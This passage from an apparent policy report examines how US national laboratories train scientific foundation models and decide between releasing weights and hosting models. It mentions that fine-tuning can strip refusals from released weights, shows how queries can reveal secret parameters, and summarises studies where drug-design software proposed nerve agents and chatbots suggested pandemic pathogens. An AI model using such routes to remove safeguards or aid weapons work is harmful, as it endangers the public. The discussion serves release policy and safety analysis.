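Each AuroraGPT run needed about 1/1,400 of the computing that the trillion-parameter model would need. At the speed assumed above, all of Aurora could finish such a run in two and a half hours.

Little evidence yet shows how good the AuroraGPT models are at science. Foreman shows that their loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token, fell steadily. This suggests that training was going well, but not that a model can help a chemist. Thakur (2025), in *AuroraGPT*, sets out detailed plans for testing scientific skill but gives no scores for the AuroraGPT models.

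Intel reported that Mula-7B scored 47.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. A model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same design and training data scored 50.5 percent after somewhat longer training. Mula-1B scored 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give. Vooturi and colleagues also ran their largest model on almost a tenth of Aurora and kept about 90 percent of the efficiency of a small run. These results show that Aurora can train ordinary language models properly. They do not show how valuable scientific data is, because Mula's training data was a general collection of text.

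AuroraGPT's data team had wanted to test that. Thakur describes a collection of about 100 million scientific papers, many of them duplicates from overlapping sources. If a paper averages 10,000 tokens, the collection contains at most a trillion tokens, a twentieth of what the trillion-parameter model would need. The rest would have to come from general text or scientific data.

Language models take text, so the team had to turn database records into written descriptions. Filling in a fixed template produced millions of nearly identical passages, which encourage a model to memorise instead of learning. Having another language model write the descriptions gave more variety, but that model tended to skip fields unless told to cover them all. The right description also depends on the reader, since a virologist and a geneticist want different information from the same record. In September 2025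 the team was still looking for a way to feed in scientific data directly.

Argonne funded AuroraGPT as a pilot from its internal research funds, and the project later received a share of INCITE computing time. It never had hundreds of staff or a reserved supercomputer, so it is not a fair test of the campaigns that Carter and colleagues proposed. It does suggest that owning an exascale machine was not enough. AERIS, a weather model trained on unusually consistent records, ran on about 95 percent of Aurora, while AuroraGPT, the general scientific model, used less than 5 percent.

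Argonne's scientists can also use many other models. By September 2025, the laboratory's own service offered about 30 models, mostly open-weight ones from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and had handled more than 8.7 million requests. It also offered four versions of AuroraGPT.

### Newer machines and the American Science Cloud

DOE has since moved towards the kind of hardware that industry uses, and has in effect chosen both of the 2023 options. In October 2025 it announced two AI machines at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox is to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice 100,000. For Oak Ridge it announced Lux, an AI machine built with AMD, and Discovery, a later system for both simulation and AI.

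On Solstice, the trillion-parameter run would take about 17 days, assuming 40 percent efficiency. Each of its 100,000 Blackwell GPUs can do roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, so together they would have about nine times Aurora's measured speed. But Solstice would not put DOE ahead of industry. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 GPUs at its Memphis site in 2025, and companies have kept building since.

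The American Science Cloud, the shared service funded in the first Genesis Mission awards, addresses access to data and models. It resembles an idea in the 2023 report's chapter on computing, a DOE-wide cloud that would give researchers computing time wherever their data are already stored. That could avoid some very long data transfers, but people would still have to label the data.

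## Open and controlled models, and the Trillion Parameter Consortium

Once a laboratory has trained a scientific foundation model, it has to decide who may use it. The word "open" can apply to any of three things:

- the training data, which other researchers need in order to check or repeat the training;
- the trained parameters, which let anyone with enough hardware run the model and train it further;
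- access to a running model, which answers users' requests while its owner keeps the parameters.

An owner can release one of these and withhold the others. Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models but not their training data. A laboratory could instead publish thousands of crystal measurements but withhold the model it trained on them.

Nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published. Anyone with a copy can keep using the model and, with a modest amount of extra training, can often remove the refusals the developer built in. If the owner instead keeps the parameters private and runs the model as a service, it can refuse requests, log who asked for what, or shut the service down.

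### Shared instruments

Carter and colleagues lean towards openness in their chapters on basic science and software. They would apply the FAIR principles to trained models and the training process as well as to data. They also want a reference library of reliable models that researchers could combine into larger ones. A scientist with a new problem would be recommended an existing model to retrain, which would take less energy than training one from scratch.

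The report is less clear about how far outside DOE this sharing would reach. The chapter on scale proposes sharing model weights (the parameters) "across the DOE complex", meaning DOE's own laboratories and facilities. The chapter on data infrastructure makes the reuse of models subject to security. A model could be shared on these terms without being available to any university.

The comparison with scientific instruments also supports less openness than it seems to. The Office of Science runs 28 user facilities, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, for tens of thousands of researchers from laboratories, universities and companies. These researchers get time on machines that DOE still controls. The equivalent for a foundation model is access to a running copy, which DOE can provide without publishing any parameters.

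The authors want tighter control over models in some fields. They warn that models for security, biomedicine and healthcare could "spread harm and pose a national threat", and say they "should only be developed as a joint effort" drawing on government agencies' expertise. This rule covers who builds a model but leaves open who may have it afterwards. Their example doesn't help much to settle that question, because it describes using a model to defend against a pathogen that somebody else engineered with AI. The cancer model they propose would fall under the rule, yet they expect the public to use it, along with doctors and government.

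### Models for nuclear weapons

The NNSA's plans are much easier to classify as open or controlled. Its chapter calls for a "master model", a foundation model of materials or of physics at many scales, to help design weapons that perform well and are quicker to make and qualify.

As in cognitive simulation, the AI model would work inside the NNSA's existing simulations and estimate the results of slow calculations, but the software would also measure how uncertain each estimate was. If the uncertainty was low enough, the simulation would use the estimate. Otherwise, it would run the original physics calculation and add the result to the training data, so that the model could handle similar cases later.

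Other models would search hundreds of reports on weapon faults and suggest causes. That search now takes staff months for a single fault. The NNSA also wants a digital twin (a continually updated virtual copy) of every deployed weapon system to show how it is ageing. For nonproliferation, AI would search satellite data, shipping records, scientific papers and social media for signs of secret nuclear programmes. But real cases are very rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

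Carter and colleagues say DOE's own experts must guide the preparation of the training data for these models, a task that "cannot be delegated to any other organization". They also expect "offensive/defensive applications of foundation models" to be widely used across national security within 20 years.

### How restricted data can restrict a model

A model trained on classified data may have to stay classified because it can repeat records it memorised, and because its output can reveal a secret without repeating any record.

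Suppose the strength *s* of a classified alloy depends on pressure *p* by the rule *s* = *a* + *bp*, where *a* and *b* are secret. A laboratory trains a model on its measurements, and the model predicts strength accurately. A user asks for the strength at a pressure of 1 and gets 5, then asks for it at 3 and gets 9. Strength rose by 4 when pressure rose by 2, so *b* = 2 and *a* = 3, and the user has worked out the secret rule from two ordinary questions.

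Weapons physics has many more variables, so an outsider would need to ask many more questions. If the outsider could only query a model that the owner was running, the owner could limit the number of questions or notice a suspicious pattern. An outsider who had the parameters could ask millions of questions in private.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if someone outside government produces it. A model trained only on public physics could therefore, in principle, generate classified output.

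Licence terms may also carry over from training data to a model's output. Carter and colleagues ask what licence should apply to code generated by a model trained partly on software under the GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. They leave the question open but say DOE should have a plan for it.

The order of training affects which models DOE can publish. If DOE trained a general model on open data first, it could publish that model and then train a private copy on classified records, without classified information reaching the public model. Carter and colleagues instead recommend starting with models based on "broad, pan-DOE data" and adapting those to particular tasks. If the broad data included weapons records, every adapted model could be restricted, including one for solar cells.

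### The hard case of molecular design

Carter and colleagues expect their proposed model for molecular design to help with new medicines, green energy and the upkeep of nuclear weapons. A rule based on scientific fields would be hard to apply to this model, because it would belong to basic chemistry, biomedicine and national security at once.

Drug designers need to predict toxicity to avoid it, but someone else could use the same predictions to find poisons. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company demonstrated this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their software normally penalized molecules for predicted toxicity. When they rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules, which would have been a separate and much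 harder step.

Restricting access to the training data would do little good in this case, because much of the relevant chemistry is already public and honest researchers need it. Publishing the parameters would let anyone change the model to favor toxic molecules, as Urbina's team did. The operator of a hosted model could block the most obvious requests and record the rest, but would still have to distinguish toxicologists from impostors.

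Hosted access therefore looks like the best default for a powerful general version of this model. Narrower versions, such as one that only designs battery electrolytes, would be better candidates for release. DOE would also have to compare each model with what is already available, since withholding a model achieves little if equally good software is free to download.

### The safeguards in the 2023 report

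Carter and colleagues propose large, shared sets of tests for scientific models. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train many copies and see where they disagree, but training 20 copies takes about 20 times as much computing as training one. Carter and colleagues think such testing could eventually account for most of the computing costs of AI. They also warn that a certificate without sound mathematics behind it would be worse than none, because people would trust it.

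The report also raises concerns about poisoned data, which are false records that an attacker plants to make a model fail. DOE's data systems would record where each dataset came from and flag suspicious ones. The report cites a 2017 method that uses such records to group the training data by source. The developer trains the model with and without each group, then discards groups that make the results worse. This is practical for a small model, but retraining a trillion-parameter model for every source would be too expensive.

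On ethics, the chapter repeats a recommendation from DOE discussions in 2021 and 2022 for an advisory framework to guide researchers and track social and technical problems. It criticizes public statements on AI for often offering broad principles without tools for applying them, but it leaves both the principles and the tools to a future framework.

All these safeguards matter more because one shared model can become a single point of failure. Bommasani and colleagues also saw an advantage in sharing, because developers can concentrate on fixing errors and bias in a few models. Openness can reduce this advantage, because the owner of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once but cannot correct copies that others have downloaded.

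The report's chapters on foundation models, the Office of Science, the NNSA, software and mathematics contain no rule for when DOE may release a model's parameters.

### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

Some of the same people took up the question of release in the Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC), an international group that Argonne announced on 10 November 2023. The announcement, reprinted in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023), lists 59 founding partners. They include 13 of DOE's 17 laboratories, universities, supercomputing centres in Europe, Asia and Australia, and companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. The consortium has three aims:

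1. to build an open community of researchers who share methods and tools for large scientific models;
2. to start and coordinate projects, on a voluntary basis, so that groups don't duplicate each other's work;
3. to create a global network of expertise and computing resources, and to help train new researchers.

The consortium mainly helps separate model-building projects cooperate. Its working groups work on shared problems such as preparing data and designing and testing models, while members build particular models such as Argonne's AuroraGPT. This arrangement is much looser than the campaigns in the 2023 report, because a voluntary body can't order a laboratory to hand over its data or reserve its supercomputer.

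The consortium and the report have many people in common. Rick Stevens, John Feddema and Jason Pruet, three of the report's six lead authors, were contacts for founding partners. Charlie Catlett, who edited the report, became the consortium's executive director.

The Trillion Parameter Consortium most likely grew out of the same discussions at Argonne and its partner laboratories as the report, rather than out of the report itself. In *Generative AI for Science*, slides from an early planning meeting, the consortium's organisers date their work on the feasibility of trillion-parameter scientific models to 2020, two years before the workshops. They also cite the report and argue that powerful enough foundation models could serve many of the uses it describes.

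The slides deal with release more directly than the report does. They call for a formal process to evaluate and test models before any general release, and note that a model straight from its main training is "not safe", but they don't include a release protocol. The organisers allowed for up to 30 percent extra computing for evaluation and later improvements. One diagram shows separate foundation models for open science and for national security, which would avoid some of the problems of mixing their data.

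AIwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025) reported that the consortium had grown from 150 to over 1,400 participants by March 2025, although elsewhere it gave the figure as over 1,200. It also reported 82 member organisations, which together ran nine of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. The article promoted the consortium's first big conference, held that July in San Jose, and covered meetings and working groups more than finished research.

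The consortium's organisers planned the same range of model sizes as for AuroraGPT, up to a trillion parameters. Neither AIwire nor Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium*, a page about the group's mission and partners, mentions a completed model of the largest size. The AuroraGPT models that Argonne had described training by December 2025 had at most 7 billion parameters. That month, DOE funded a team called ModCon to build shared scientific models.

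So far the consortium has been more successful at bringing people together than at producing a trillion-parameter model. That collaboration still has some value, since shared tests and data are useful for models of any size.

### Commercial models on classified machines

The weapons laboratories have turned to companies for general-purpose models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos planned to run the machine on a classified network. The work was to include nuclear security, and OpenAI said staff with security clearances would advise on safety.

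Under this arrangement the parameters are on a government machine but remain the company's secret. Scientists can ask classified questions without sending them to an outside data centre. But they get much less of the openness Carter and colleagues wanted for science, because they can't inspect the training data or publish the model for others to test. Weapons researchers, who can't publish much of their work anyway, may accept that more easily than university chemists would.

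DOE's secret knowledge has also helped control a commercial model that the public can use. In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had developed with the NNSA and DOE laboratories to separate harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as those about power stations or medicine. The company reported 96 percent accuracy in early tests. A filter like this works only while the company runs the model, because anyone who had the parameters could run the model without it.

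### The arguments for openness and control

Reproducibility is a strong reason to open scientific models. Carter and colleagues want detailed records of the data and methods behind each model so that other scientists can repeat the work. A published copy of a model stays the same, but a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, and a result that depended on it may then be impossible to check.

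Researchers also need a model's parameters, not just its answers, to examine its internal workings. The Office of Science chapter describes early methods for doing this to see whether a model has learned real physics.

AIwire argues for access, saying that companies keep their data, techniques and parameters as trade secrets, while science does better in an open and collaborative setting. This argument is convincing for most climate, fusion and materials research, where few groups could afford to train a large model. Access to a running model would meet part of that need, but researchers would depend on whoever runs it.

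The first argument for controlled models is the risk of misuse. The consortium's slides on risk link to a 2023 paper by Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* They asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and given advice on obtaining them. No comparison group used only ordinary web searches, so the exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots added. It does support the paper's recommendation that outside experts test models before release.

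Confidentiality is a separate reason to control access to a model, even a harmless one. Carter and colleagues want models to learn from the confidential data of power companies and battery makers. These companies may refuse to take part if a published model could reveal some of that data to competitors, a risk that remains even with federated learning.

The argument from international competition is harder to assess. Carter and colleagues describe a race for leadership in AI, which seems to favour keeping the best models at home. But in the NNSA chapter they warn that rivals could quickly catch up in weapons simulation by combining advances from unrelated fields, such as computer vision and language processing. If they are right, restricting a model protects the data behind it better than it protects a lead in AI methods, which other countries can develop from published research.
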